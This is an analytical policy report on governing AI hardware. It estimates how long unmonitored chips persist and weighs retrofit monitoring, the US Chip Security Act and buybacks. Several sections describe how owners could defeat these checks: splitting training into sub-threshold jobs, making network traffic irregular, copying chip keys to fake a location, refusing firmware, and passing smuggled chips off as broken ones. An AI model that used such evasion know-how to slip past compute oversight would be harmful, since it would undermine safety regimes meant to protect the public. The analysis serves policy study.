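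The formula counts time from the day the last unmonitored machine is sold. Until then, factories keep adding to the stock, and it could take years to design a trustworthy governance feature and put it into every new chip. A rule announced in advance also gives buyers a reason to buy more unmonitored machines before it takes effect.

For phones and PCs, whose numbers are roughly steady, a year of delay pushes every date in the table back by one year. The penalty for AI chips is much larger, because their stock is growing so fast. If it grows by a factor g each year, each year of delay multiplies N0 by g, and the extra time needed to shrink to the same number of chips is:

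1 + h × log2(g) years

With g = 3.3, a one-year delay sets oversight back by about six years if the half-life is three years, and by nearly ten if it is five. Even if growth slows to 2.5 times a year, the setback is five years at the shorter half-life. A governance feature that is easy to defeat but ready soon could therefore be more valuable than a better one that arrives two years later, if manufacturers could strengthen it afterward.

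### Shares and amounts

Rapid growth also supports the main argument for waiting. If the world's AI computing power grows 3.3 times a year, it will be 36 times today's level in three years, and today's chips will supply under 3% of it even if none of them fails. After five years they will supply about 0.3%. Epoch AI similarly leaves wear and retirement out of its growth estimate because chips are added far faster than they are lost. On this view, overseers could concentrate on new chips, since the old ones will soon supply a negligible share of computing power.

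Scher and colleagues rejected this objection to tracking down existing chips. They think the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, even if those chips are a tiny share of the world's total. A training run doesn't need more computing just because other people have bought more chips.

At the end of 2025 the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of that is 200,000. If somebody gathered and networked that 1%, it would perform 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second at peak speed and reach 10^26 FLOP in 500,000 seconds, or about six days. At 30% of peak it would take 19 days. Even after the 20 to 33 years it takes for the stock to fall to 1%, the remaining chips could still do a training run as large as those behind some of the leading models of 2026.

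Reaching a harmless amount takes far longer. The whole stock would have to halve about 20 times to fall to 16 H100-equivalents, which would take 61 years if the half-life is three years and 101 years if it is five.

The example overstates the danger of a single huge secret run because it assumes that somebody gathers the surviving chips. A surviving 1% would probably be scattered among thousands of owners, and running 200,000 H100s in one place would take about 260 megawatts, which power companies and anyone checking satellite images would notice. The example does not overstate the danger of small runs, because satellite images would not reveal the same chips in clusters of 16.

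Like the treaty's limit of 16 chips, the amount of unmonitored hardware that can safely remain falls with algorithmic progress. If progress cuts the computation needed to train a given model by a factor *a* each year, the old stock must shrink by the same factor to keep the number of dangerous models it could train constant. Its half-life would have to be ln(2)/ln(*a*) years, which is seven and a half months at threefold progress and less than five months at sixfold. Even at the rate of slightly under twofold that Patel and Han measured for very small models, about half of the machines would have to disappear each year, and no class of computer is replaced nearly that fast. With a half-life of three years and threefold progress, the unmonitored stock loses a fifth of its machines each year, but its capacity to train a given model still grows 2.4-fold.

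This result applies to the stock of machines as a whole, not to any one owner, who would still need enough machines to pose a danger. It also holds only while algorithms keep improving. If they stopped improving, or a ban on research worked, waiting would steadily reduce the danger.

### Whether defenders' growing lead makes old chips harmless

Supporters of waiting can accept that amounts matter and still argue that old chips become less dangerous. Suppose every new AI chip had a governance feature from today, and the old ones had a half-life of five years. After three years, 13 million unmonitored H100-equivalents would remain, alongside some 700 million monitored ones. Companies and governments using the monitored chips would have over 50 times as much computing power, which they could use to find software flaws, watch for attacks and design vaccines. They would probably also have better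 models than any that a secret project trained on old chips.

This is a good answer when the outcome depends on who is ahead. For example, an AI system that can find flaws in software is less useful to a criminal if a stronger system found the same flaws a year earlier.

The answer is weaker for harms that superior computing cannot block. Scher and colleagues expect some technologies to favor the attacker permanently, and name biological weapons as a possible case. A better model may design a vaccine in a day, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. Even where defense eventually wins, they expect a period when AI can attack critical systems that nobody has yet secured.

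Defenders' lead also depends on policies that some advocates of oversight want to reverse. The stock of monitored chips must keep growing, and their owners must keep training stronger models on them. Under the draft treaty they could not train such models, so their extra chips would mostly run existing systems. If governments also cut chip production, old chips would keep a large share for much longer. The share argument therefore depends on AI development continuing at something like its present speed.

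The argument hardly applies to consumer machines. The total computing power of phones, PCs and gaming cards is growing slowly, so old machines lose their share only as fast as owners scrap them. With a half-life of 3.5 years, 55% of today's gaming cards would still be working after three years.

### Windows 11 and its security chip

Microsoft has already done something close to this with PCs. Since 2016, it has required new PC models to include version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores cryptographic keys and can help prove which software a computer has started. Windows 11, released in October 2021, requires TPM 2.0 to run. Support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, after which its users no longer received free security updates unless they joined an extension program.

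The rules shut out several million PCs according to heise's *Windows 10*, but the market research firm Canalys had estimated in 2023 that about 240 million, a fifth of those affected, could not move to Windows 11. In practice, the processor requirement excludes most PCs made before about 2018. With the half-life of 4.2 years used above, close to 30% of such machines should still have been in use when support ended. The Canalys figure suggests a half-life nearer three years, so PCs may go out of use somewhat faster than the table implies.

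Many people who could have switched did not do so in time. In November 2025, the month after support ended, 42.7% of Windows desktops still ran Windows 10 and 53.7% ran Windows 11, according to figures from the web analytics company Statcounter cited in TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling*. Microsoft announced that Windows 11 had passed a billion users toward the end of 2025, according to *Windows 11 breaks the billion-user mark, faster than Windows 10* (Pippig, 2026). Combined with the two shares, that implies about 800 million Windows 10 users. Applying 42.7% to the earlier estimate of 1.5 billion PCs gives 640 million.

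The share then fell quickly, to 26.27% by February 2026, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* (2026). People could not have bought enough computers to cause this. A fall of 16 percentage points is over 200 million PCs, and manufacturers sell only about 60 million in three months. Most of the change must have come from owners who installed Windows 11 on machines that already had the security chip. Some may have come from Statcounter's method, which samples visits to a limited number of websites.

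*Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reported that 16.9% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10 in July 2026 and that migration was slowing. That figure came from Lansweeper, a company that tracks computers for organizations, so it is not directly comparable with Statcounter's. *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (Le Comptoir du Hardware, 2026) put Windows 11 at more than 70% of Windows PCs in October 2026, five years after its release, which means up to 30% ran an older version.

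Charging for updates had some effect. Businesses can buy Windows 10 updates for up to three years, at a price that rises each year. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) gives the coming increase as the main reason for a new round of upgrades. But owners who went without the updates paid nothing, and their computers kept working.

Conditions for the switch to Windows 11 were unusually good. One company controlled the software, the upgrade was free, most PCs already contained the required chip, and staying behind was risky because the average Windows 10 machine had about three times as many known security flaws as one with Windows 11. A governance feature would offer owners no such benefit, and some would keep an old machine because it lacked the feature. The flaws are also a reason for caution about relying on defenders' computing power, since at least one PC in six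 was not using the safer system Microsoft had already made.

### Ozone-destroying gases in old refrigerators

Governments relied on the same method for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted their production, and later amendments led developed countries to end nearly all of it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The protocol did not require anyone to collect the gases already inside refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. These stores, which researchers call banks, have been leaking ever since, and foam in the walls of buildings can leak for decades.

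In 2020, Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated that the banks of ozone-depleting gases still held in old equipment and foam were larger than international assessments had assumed. If nobody recovers these gases, they could delay the closing of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years and warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would. Waiting for the equipment to be replaced was still tolerable, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas released. Each refrigerator scrapped properly reduced the damage a little, and slow leaks delayed the recovery without preventing it. With computers, a single remaining cluster could do harm by training a dangerous model, even if many others had been scrapped.

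The leaks also made cheating harder to detect. Emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, rose by about a quarter after 2012, although reported production had fallen to almost nothing. Scientists had to rule out old foam and demolished buildings as the source before concluding that somebody was making the gas again, and they later traced around half of the increase to eastern China. They could do this because the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. Overseers could not sample the world's computing this way. As long as hundreds of millions of old machines remained in legal use, an illegally made chip without a governance feature could pass for an old one.

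## Adding monitoring to machines already in use

A retrofit could let overseers check a machine years before its owner replaces it. Some are programs that an owner can install in minutes, while others are sealed equipment that technicians would have to fit to each server. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), software and firmware are the quickest to deploy but depend on whatever security the chip already has, while added hardware takes longer to install and is harder to defeat. The table also includes equipment placed around the chips.

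| Retrofit | What it can show | What it needs from the existing chip | Who must cooperate | Machines it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | Rough location, level of use and, with signed records, which software and model the owner loaded | A secret key built in at manufacture; without one, the owner can fake the answers | The owner | Recent data-center chips; PCs and phones less reliably |
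| Firmware update | The same, plus counts of operations; it can also stop a chip that has no license | Firmware that accepts only updates signed by the manufacturer | The manufacturer and the owner | Data-center chips, consoles, and phones, PCs and gaming cards that still get updates |
| New parts on the circuit board | Training or inference, from traffic between servers; possibly the model, by reading memory | A replaceable network card or a free slot | Server makers, the owner and technicians on site | Servers and some desktop PCs |
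| Equipment around the chips | That the chips are in the building, and usually whether they are training a model | Nothing | The operator and inspectors | Data centers and other known clusters |

### Software that the owner installs

The best-known example is Fleet Intelligence, a service for companies that run many Nvidia chips. Nvidia announced it as an optional product in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. The customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings of power, temperature, errors and usage to a cloud service, and it cannot change how a GPU is configured or what it does. According to Nvidia's page introducing the finished product, the service is free.

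The agent also performs attestation, a check that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key that Nvidia built into it, and an Nvidia server compares the result with the expected values. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can send readings but not attest to them through this service. The page lists no support for the still older A100s and V100s that fill the secondhand market.

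The service can also estimate where a chip is from server readings and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. The chip's owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen takes at least 17 milliseconds.

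*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such a network would need several dozen timing servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to identify a building. The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If an owner can copy the key out, a computer in Singapore can respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

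Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.5% of the 21 million AI chips sold by late 2025. The service has been optional, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require it at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia said it aims to help "combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion," according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). It gave no start date. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

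Nvidia can enforce this rule because neoclouds want to keep buying its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region similarly had to join a monitoring program to become official partners. Nvidia would have no such leverage over someone who bought used chips from a reseller and wants nothing more from Nvidia.

Other software can show what a chip was used for. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing tools that use keys inside the processor and GPU to sign a record of the code and data loaded for a training run. An auditor with that record can confirm which model the developer trained. But Petrie and Aarne point out that nothing stops the developer from running other software that keeps no record. To rule out a secret run, the auditor would have to account for all of the chip's working time, including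 the hours when its owner says it was idle.

### Firmware updates

Many chips have Secure Boot, a check that allows a device to start only with firmware its manufacturer has signed. Some also block a return to an older version. An owner who installs monitoring firmware on such a chip therefore cannot remove it as easily as they could an ordinary program.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes firmware that lets a chip work only while it holds a current license from a regulator. If inspectors found chips missing from a site, the regulator would stop renewing those chips' licenses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a similar design that slows a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its license lapses. At that speed, 16 H100s would need two years instead of a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft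 treaty's monitoring begins.

The manufacturer has to write and sign the firmware update, or at least help with it, because the designs are secret. But a server contains parts from several manufacturers, each with its own firmware. A maker of network cards might cooperate even if the maker of the AI chip refused.

Firmware is also weaker against an opponent with physical access to the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* distinguishes between kinds of opponent. Companies trying to avoid a fee or a reporting duty would mostly look for software flaws, which manufacturers can fix. A government laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip physically, but doing the same to thousands of chips would be very expensive. A software-only exploit would be more serious, since one person could publish it and every owner could use it.

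Nvidia opposes any feature that would disable a chip remotely. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors," because anyone who gained control of it could shut down hospitals' scanners as well as data centers. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip of 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made users trust the technology less. Nvidia contrasts such built-in features with optional software that users control.

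The objection is stronger against a switch with a single master key than against read-only monitoring, which Nvidia already supplies and will now require of some customers. Chips that accept only firmware signed by Nvidia already depend on one company's key, and their owners' main protection against a harmful update is that they can refuse to install it. Researchers have suggested dividing control of a license among several governments so that no single government could switch off the others' chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates that idea as speculative and expects states that import their chips to resist remote disabling on grounds of sovereignty.

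### New parts on the circuit board

Petrie and Aarne propose adding a "guarantee processor", a small separate computer that monitors the AI chip and checks whether its work follows agreed rules. It could then sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the code or the model. Because it is simpler than an AI chip, its designers could publish the whole design, and rival governments could examine it for hidden functions.

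The network card is a promising place to add monitoring because such cards carry all the traffic between servers in a large training run. The card can also read the AI chip's memory directly, so it might identify the model as well as detect training. A server's management module, which handles tasks such as power control, is easier to replace but does not carry the main flow of data, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. A device in a spare slot has a similar weakness, and Nvidia's current privacy protections block other companies' devices from reading the chip's memory.

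The owner must not be able to unplug or bypass any added part. Petrie and Aarne would put the chip and the new processor inside a sealed enclosure that either shows signs of tampering or permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. Banks and governments have used such enclosures for decades to protect encryption devices. Only four devices on sale had the highest US security rating for this kind of protection in April 2025. AI chips also give off much more heat than encryption devices, and the enclosure must let that heat out.

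False alarms would be a serious problem in a big data center, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a site with 100,000 chips would have 10,000 a year, or 27 a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the site would lose 10% of its chips a year, on top of the 9% that David Bader estimates fail anyway. Enclosures that only record tampering would be much cheaper to run, but inspectors would have to visit to see the evidence.

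Fitting the parts would be a large but manageable job for chips whose location is known. If every server held eight AI chips, the 21 million sold by late 2025 would be in about 2.6 million servers. A thousand technicians who each modified ten servers a day would need 260 working days, a little over a year. Phones and most laptops could not be modified this way because they have no suitable slot, and technicians would have to enter millions of homes to reach the gaming cards.

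### Equipment placed around the chips

A data center already meters its electricity and network traffic, and a large training run affects both. It draws high power for weeks, and its servers exchange data in a regular pattern. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs trained on such signals, together with readings of how busy the chips and their memory are, recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The overseer does not need to read any code or data. These signals do not identify the model, so an inspector would need one of the other retrofits to do that.

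The test used cloud systems whose customers were not trying to hide anything. At a site running 1,000 jobs a day, the method would still misclassify about 50. Researchers have not systematically tested how well it works against people who disguise training as something else. One way to disguise training is to split it into smaller jobs. By one calculation, the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could have been presented as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also make the traffic less regular. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, which were spread across several continents, synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

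Training is becoming harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the best of them, so much of the computing looks like inference. An inspector would therefore want several independent signals, because an operator would have to falsify all of them consistently.

Cameras, seals and resident inspectors can also help monitor machines already in use. Scher and colleagues would begin with ongoing physical access to chips in the treaty's declared facilities, because they see no other workable option for current chips except destroying them. Physical access could start soonest because it needs no new chip technology, but it works only in buildings the overseer already knows about.

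### How long development would take

Several published timetables draw on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated how long governance features would take to develop and spread, depending on how determined the opponents were. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they estimated that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in meters, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

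Scher and colleagues used the report's estimates for a rival government that would cheat secretly but has much to lose if caught. Strong protection against such an opponent would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions could be ready in months. They had seen little progress since the report came out, so they still expected two to five years from late 2025. Adding the finished feature to existing chips would take another one to two years, provided somebody was already tracking the chips, for a total of three to seven years.

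| Source | Feature | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* | Firmware that requires a license | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a more robust version |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years |
| Scher and colleagues | Strong feature developed, then fitted to tracked chips | 3 to 7 years |
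| Petrie and Aarne | Feature built into new chips, until they displace older ones in frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Aarne, Fist and Withers | Built-in meters, until they are widespread | 5.5 to 8 years |

All of these are expert guesses, and some assume more than others. The six-month estimate for firmware excludes the time needed to persuade a manufacturer and the owners. Petrie and Aarne count from the day a manufacturer begins serious work until old chips are no longer useful at the frontier, rather than until the chips fail.

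Developers have so far built mostly the easier kinds of monitoring. Fleet Intelligence is in commercial use, and Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that monitors a chip by measuring its power use in detail. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated software that checks a chip's location as feasible in the near term. It classed tamper-resistant meters and off-switches as still needing research, and noted that the meters had no functional prototype. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the firmware could falsify the counts.

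Petrie and Aarne had hoped for a complete system by 2027, in time for the large data centers planned for the rest of the decade. The meters were still at the research stage in 2026, so planners should not count on strong retrofits before about 2029. Until then, inspectors, power meters and simple software would have to do the monitoring.

### Owners who refuse and chips that go silent

An owner can refuse any of these retrofits, and the owners who most need watching have the most reason to refuse. Refusing takes no skill, since an owner can leave the agent uninstalled, keep the old firmware or disconnect the machine from the internet. A license requirement does not help, because a chip that never received the new firmware runs without a license.

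The overseer would notice only that some chips do not respond, which can have innocent causes. If 9% of AI chips fail each year, about 1.9 million of the 21 million sold by late 2025 would stop responding annually. That is four times the estimated number of chips smuggled into China, so smuggled chips could easily pass for broken ones. The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, but this helps only if somebody registered the chips first. A remote check can confirm a registered chip's location but cannot find an unregistered chip, which is why Scher and colleagues attach a condition to their estimate of one or two years.

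Governments could pressure owners to accept monitoring by including it in security patches. Anyone who refused it would also go without fixes for newly discovered flaws. This would reach many people who accept updates automatically, and it would need no new way of distributing software.

Adding monitoring through software patches would weaken everyone's security. If people came to see patches as surveillance, some would turn them off. If just 5% of the world's 1.5 billion PCs stopped receiving patches, criminals would have 75 million more vulnerable machines to attack, compared with the several million in the largest botnets. A hijacked PC is also unmonitored, and the person controlling it has no connection with its registered owner. The policy could therefore give criminals more hidden computing power than it brought under oversight.

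Sony's experience with the PlayStation 3 suggests that many serious users would refuse a monitoring update. In April 2010 the company issued an update that stopped the console from running Linux, an operating system that some buyers used for scientific computing. Owners could decline, but they then lost access to Sony's online games. The US Air Force, which was building a research cluster from more than 1,700 of the consoles, had no use for the games and could keep the old firmware. Other owners sued, and Sony eventually paid a settlement.

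A better arrangement would provide security patches without conditions and make monitoring a condition of getting things that large operators need, such as new chips, repairs and technical support. It would cover most big clusters and very few private owners. Nvidia's rule for neoclouds works roughly this way.

### How far a firmware update spreads on PCs

In 2026 the PC industry had to make a small change to the firmware of nearly every Windows computer. PCs have their own version of Secure Boot, which uses certificates stored in the firmware to decide which software may start the machine. Microsoft issued the original certificates in 2011, and two were due to expire in June 2026 and another in October.

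Microsoft created the replacements in 2023 and began offering them the following year. Most PCs could receive them through ordinary Windows updates, but each PC maker had to approve one of the new certificates with the master key it holds for its own machines. Some models also needed a separate firmware update from the manufacturer first. A mistake in this part of the firmware can stop a PC from starting, so Microsoft introduced the change in stages, starting with models on which its data showed that the update worked.

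Microsoft did not send the new certificates to Windows 10 users outside its extension program. Windows 10 ran on one in six of organizations' PCs in July 2026. If that share holds for all 1.5 billion PCs, up to 250 million, minus those in the program, could have missed the update for this reason alone. PCs whose makers had stopped supporting them, and those with Secure Boot switched off, add to the total. Machines without the new certificates still start normally and lose only later protections for the startup process, so many owners will never notice.

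This was close to the best case for a firmware retrofit. The change was small, helped the owner and came from a company that already updates most of the world's PCs. There were also about three years between the new certificates and the first expiry. A governance feature would need new code for hundreds of models and would bring the owner no benefit. It would also have to reach the graphics card, whose firmware these updates do not change. Such a program might cover most PCs in use after several years, but it would very likely leave hundreds of millions uncovered.

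Phones would probably follow the same pattern, since manufacturers stop updating older models that people still use. Consoles would be the easiest consumer machines to cover. Three companies make nearly all of them, and most owners connect to an online service. They are also among the least worrying, because they normally run only software the manufacturer has approved.

### The US Chip Security Act

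The United States is close to passing a law that would require monitoring for some AI chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill.

On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for that plan for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of early December, Congress had not passed the combined bill, which would also need the president's signature.

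In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The company's decision three weeks later to require location checks of neoclouds makes Foster's account more believable.

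*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered to the House, shows what the law would probably cover, although negotiators may have changed the text since. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A location check by signal delay would qualify, as would periodic inspections or a trusted company's statement that it still has the chips. Commerce could later require stronger mechanisms. It would have two years to assess them and up to two more to impose them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, they might not apply until the end of 2030.

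The bill would do little about chips already sold. A chip that has been in a Malaysian data center since 2024 would come under the requirement only if its owner sold or moved it, and a smuggler would not report the sale. The bill's most useful power over chips already in use is that Commerce could check the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of them. But the bill does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, where about 72% of AI computing power is. It also leaves out chips not meant for AI data centers, and so nearly all consumer machines. It does not direct the department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to a chip.

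*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the bill's long deadlines and its reliance on "periodic" inspections. If an operator knows when inspectors will come, it can return borrowed chips to the building for the day, so visits should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits for the same reason. Even with this change, the law would mainly help trace chips sold from 2027 or 2028 onward.

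### Whether a computer can refuse one kind of program

The writer Cory Doctorow has long argued that no retrofit could make an ordinary computer safe from its owner. In his 2011 talk *The Coming War on General Computation*, he pointed out that engineers know how to build a computer that runs any program, but not one that runs every program except those someone wants to forbid. A device that seems limited, such as a games console, is a complete computer with extra software that monitors what the owner does and blocks some of it.

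Doctorow concluded that such software has to hide from the owner or block the owner's commands, or the owner would delete it. He also concluded that once a computer can hide programs from its owner, criminals can use the same ability. His example was Sony BMG, which in 2005 sold music CDs that secretly installed copy protection on customers' PCs. The software concealed any file whose name began with certain characters, and virus writers soon gave their files such names. He expected more industries to ask for controls of this kind as computers became part of cars, radios and medical devices.

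Nvidia's experience supports him. The company tried to limit cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards sold in 2021, but by the following year miners had recovered the cards' full speed.

Supporters of compute governance reply that measuring the quantity of computing is enough, so they do not need to recognize forbidden programs. A cloud company can add up the hours that each customer uses its chips and alert a regulator when the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A chip with a lapsed license can slow down whatever program it is running. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* argues that its licensing system would probably be simpler than the mining limit because the firmware would not have to tell one kind of work from another.

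This works well for training runs in data centers, because few other activities use thousands of AI chips for months, and regulators can ask the operators of those few to explain what they are doing. It fails when the dangerous work is small. A gaming PC may use no more computing to run a model with 32 billion parameters than to run a game for an evening, so any limit low enough to stop the model would also stop the game. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar finding by Puri that thresholds low enough to block attacks by miniature AI systems would disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

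To control such a machine, an overseer would have to inspect its programs, and Doctorow's objections would apply in full. The inspection software would have to recognize a dangerous model even after its owner had altered or encrypted the file, and keep working on a computer whose owner wanted to remove it.

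## Buying back or confiscating machines

An owner with a computer at home can eventually remove any monitoring program from it. A government that cannot accept this risk could offer to buy the machine, force the owner to sell it, move it to a monitored building where the owner can still use it remotely, or seize it without paying. The compliance estimates in the table are judgments based on past campaigns against guns, radios and cryptocurrency mining.

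| Option | Legal basis in the United States | Main costs | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary purchase | Congress only has to provide the money | Market price or more, and collection | High for machines nobody wants, low for the rest |
| Compulsory purchase | Eminent domain, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment | Market price, collection, enforcement, lawsuits | Around 70% where records exist, less elsewhere |
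| Monitored storage with remote use | Regulation, perhaps with compensation for the move and lost use | Transport and data-center space | High for companies, impractical for most households |
| Seizure without payment | Forfeiture of illegal goods, or possibly a ban on possession | Searches and enforcement | Low unless officials know who has the machines |

### What the law requires

Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use, to acquire AI chips. The Fifth Amendment would require it to pay the owners "just compensation," which courts usually set at fair market value. Courts disregard price changes caused by the government's own project, so officials could not announce a ban, wait for prices to collapse and pay the lower price. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case about raisins, that the compensation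 requirement covers movable goods as well as land.

A ban on possession is harder to classify, because the owner can destroy the item or sell it abroad and the government never takes it. In 2018 federal regulators ordered owners of bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, to destroy or surrender them without payment. Courts rejected claims for compensation, partly because the regulators were interpreting a much older ban on machine guns. The Supreme Court later struck down the order for other reasons. No old law bans gaming cards, so their owners would have a stronger claim to compensation. *Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003), a study of that country's gun buyback, reports the legal scholar Frank Zimring's view that any new US gun ban would probably have to offer compensation.

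The government can seize smuggled chips without paying, since the holder never had a right to them. It might also try to avoid paying by claiming an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court denied full compensation to companies whose oil depots the US Army had destroyed in Manila as Japanese troops approached. That ruling would only weakly support refusing to pay for home computers collected over several years.

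Other governments face similar limits. China's constitution requires the state to pay compensation when it expropriates private property, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid owners about £90 million.

For small clusters, Scher and colleagues would let owners choose between selling their chips to the government and keeping them in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidized electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price to make sure nobody repaired them. Companies that already use their chips over a network would lose little by moving them there. Gaming cards are poorly suited to this arrangement because 10 million high-end cards drawing 500 watts each would need 5 gigawatts of data-center power, more than four times what the large Indiana site uses.

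### What it would cost

The cost of a buyback is:

(units × price) + collection + replacement

Replacement here means the money an owner needs, on top of the price received for the old machine, to buy a monitored one that does the same job.

Gun buybacks give some idea of the cost of collection. The Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997) reports that the federal government paid the states about A$57 million to run the scheme and set aside another A$4 million for publicity. That comes to A$95 (about US$68 at the time) for each of the 640,000 guns collected. According to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020), New Zealand's police had expected to spend NZ$18 million on administration, but the final figure could reach NZ$35 million. That would be about NZ$570 (roughly US$370) per gun.

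Shops and postal services could collect computers more cheaply than police can collect guns. The table uses assumed collection costs of $100 for a gaming card, $50 for a PC and $20 for a phone. The prices are also assumed, except for the price of the clusters, which is based on the draft treaty's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s.

| Machines | Units | Price each | Purchase | Collection | Replacement | Total |
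|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, if they hold 1% of the AI chip stock at the end of 2025 | 200,000 H100-equivalents | $31,250 | $6.3 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $9 billion |
| High-end gaming cards, if they are one card in 20 | 10 million | $2,000 | $20 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | $26 billion |
| Half of all gaming cards | 100 million | $500 | $50 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion |
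| All PCs | 1.5 billion | $300 | $450 billion | $75 billion | $600 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| All phones | 5 billion | $150 | $750 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $1.9 trillion |

The first row leaves out large data centers, which could stay in place under supervision. The replacement cost in that row covers 260 megawatts of monitored data-center space, at about $10 million per megawatt, where the former owners could rent computing. If the owners kept their chips and the government paid only for the space and for moving the chips there, the total would fall to less than $3 billion.

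A group of rich countries could afford to buy the small clusters and the gaming cards. Buying every PC and phone would cost about $3 trillion, or 2.5% of the world's yearly output. Replacing them at current sales would also take more than four years for phones and six for PCs, even if every new machine went to somebody who had handed in an old one.

### What owners would lose

An old computer's market price is much less than its owner would lose by going without one. In surveys published in 2019 by Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American internet user wanted $17,530 a year to give up search engines and $8,414 to give up email. At those rates, a user would want about $500 to give up both for a week, more than the $300 assumed for a used PC. These are survey answers, and many people could borrow a machine for a week. But many households also need a phone to get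 into a bank account or prove their identity, so a buyback would have to supply the new machine before taking the old one.

Hospitals have more to lose from giving up their computers. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack locked computers across England's health service for about a week. The service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the government put the total cost at £92 million. A planned exchange would be less disruptive than an attack, but hospitals cannot replace computers built into scanners or laboratory instruments without the manufacturer's approval. Monitoring those machines in place would make more sense, since a hospital is easy to inspect.

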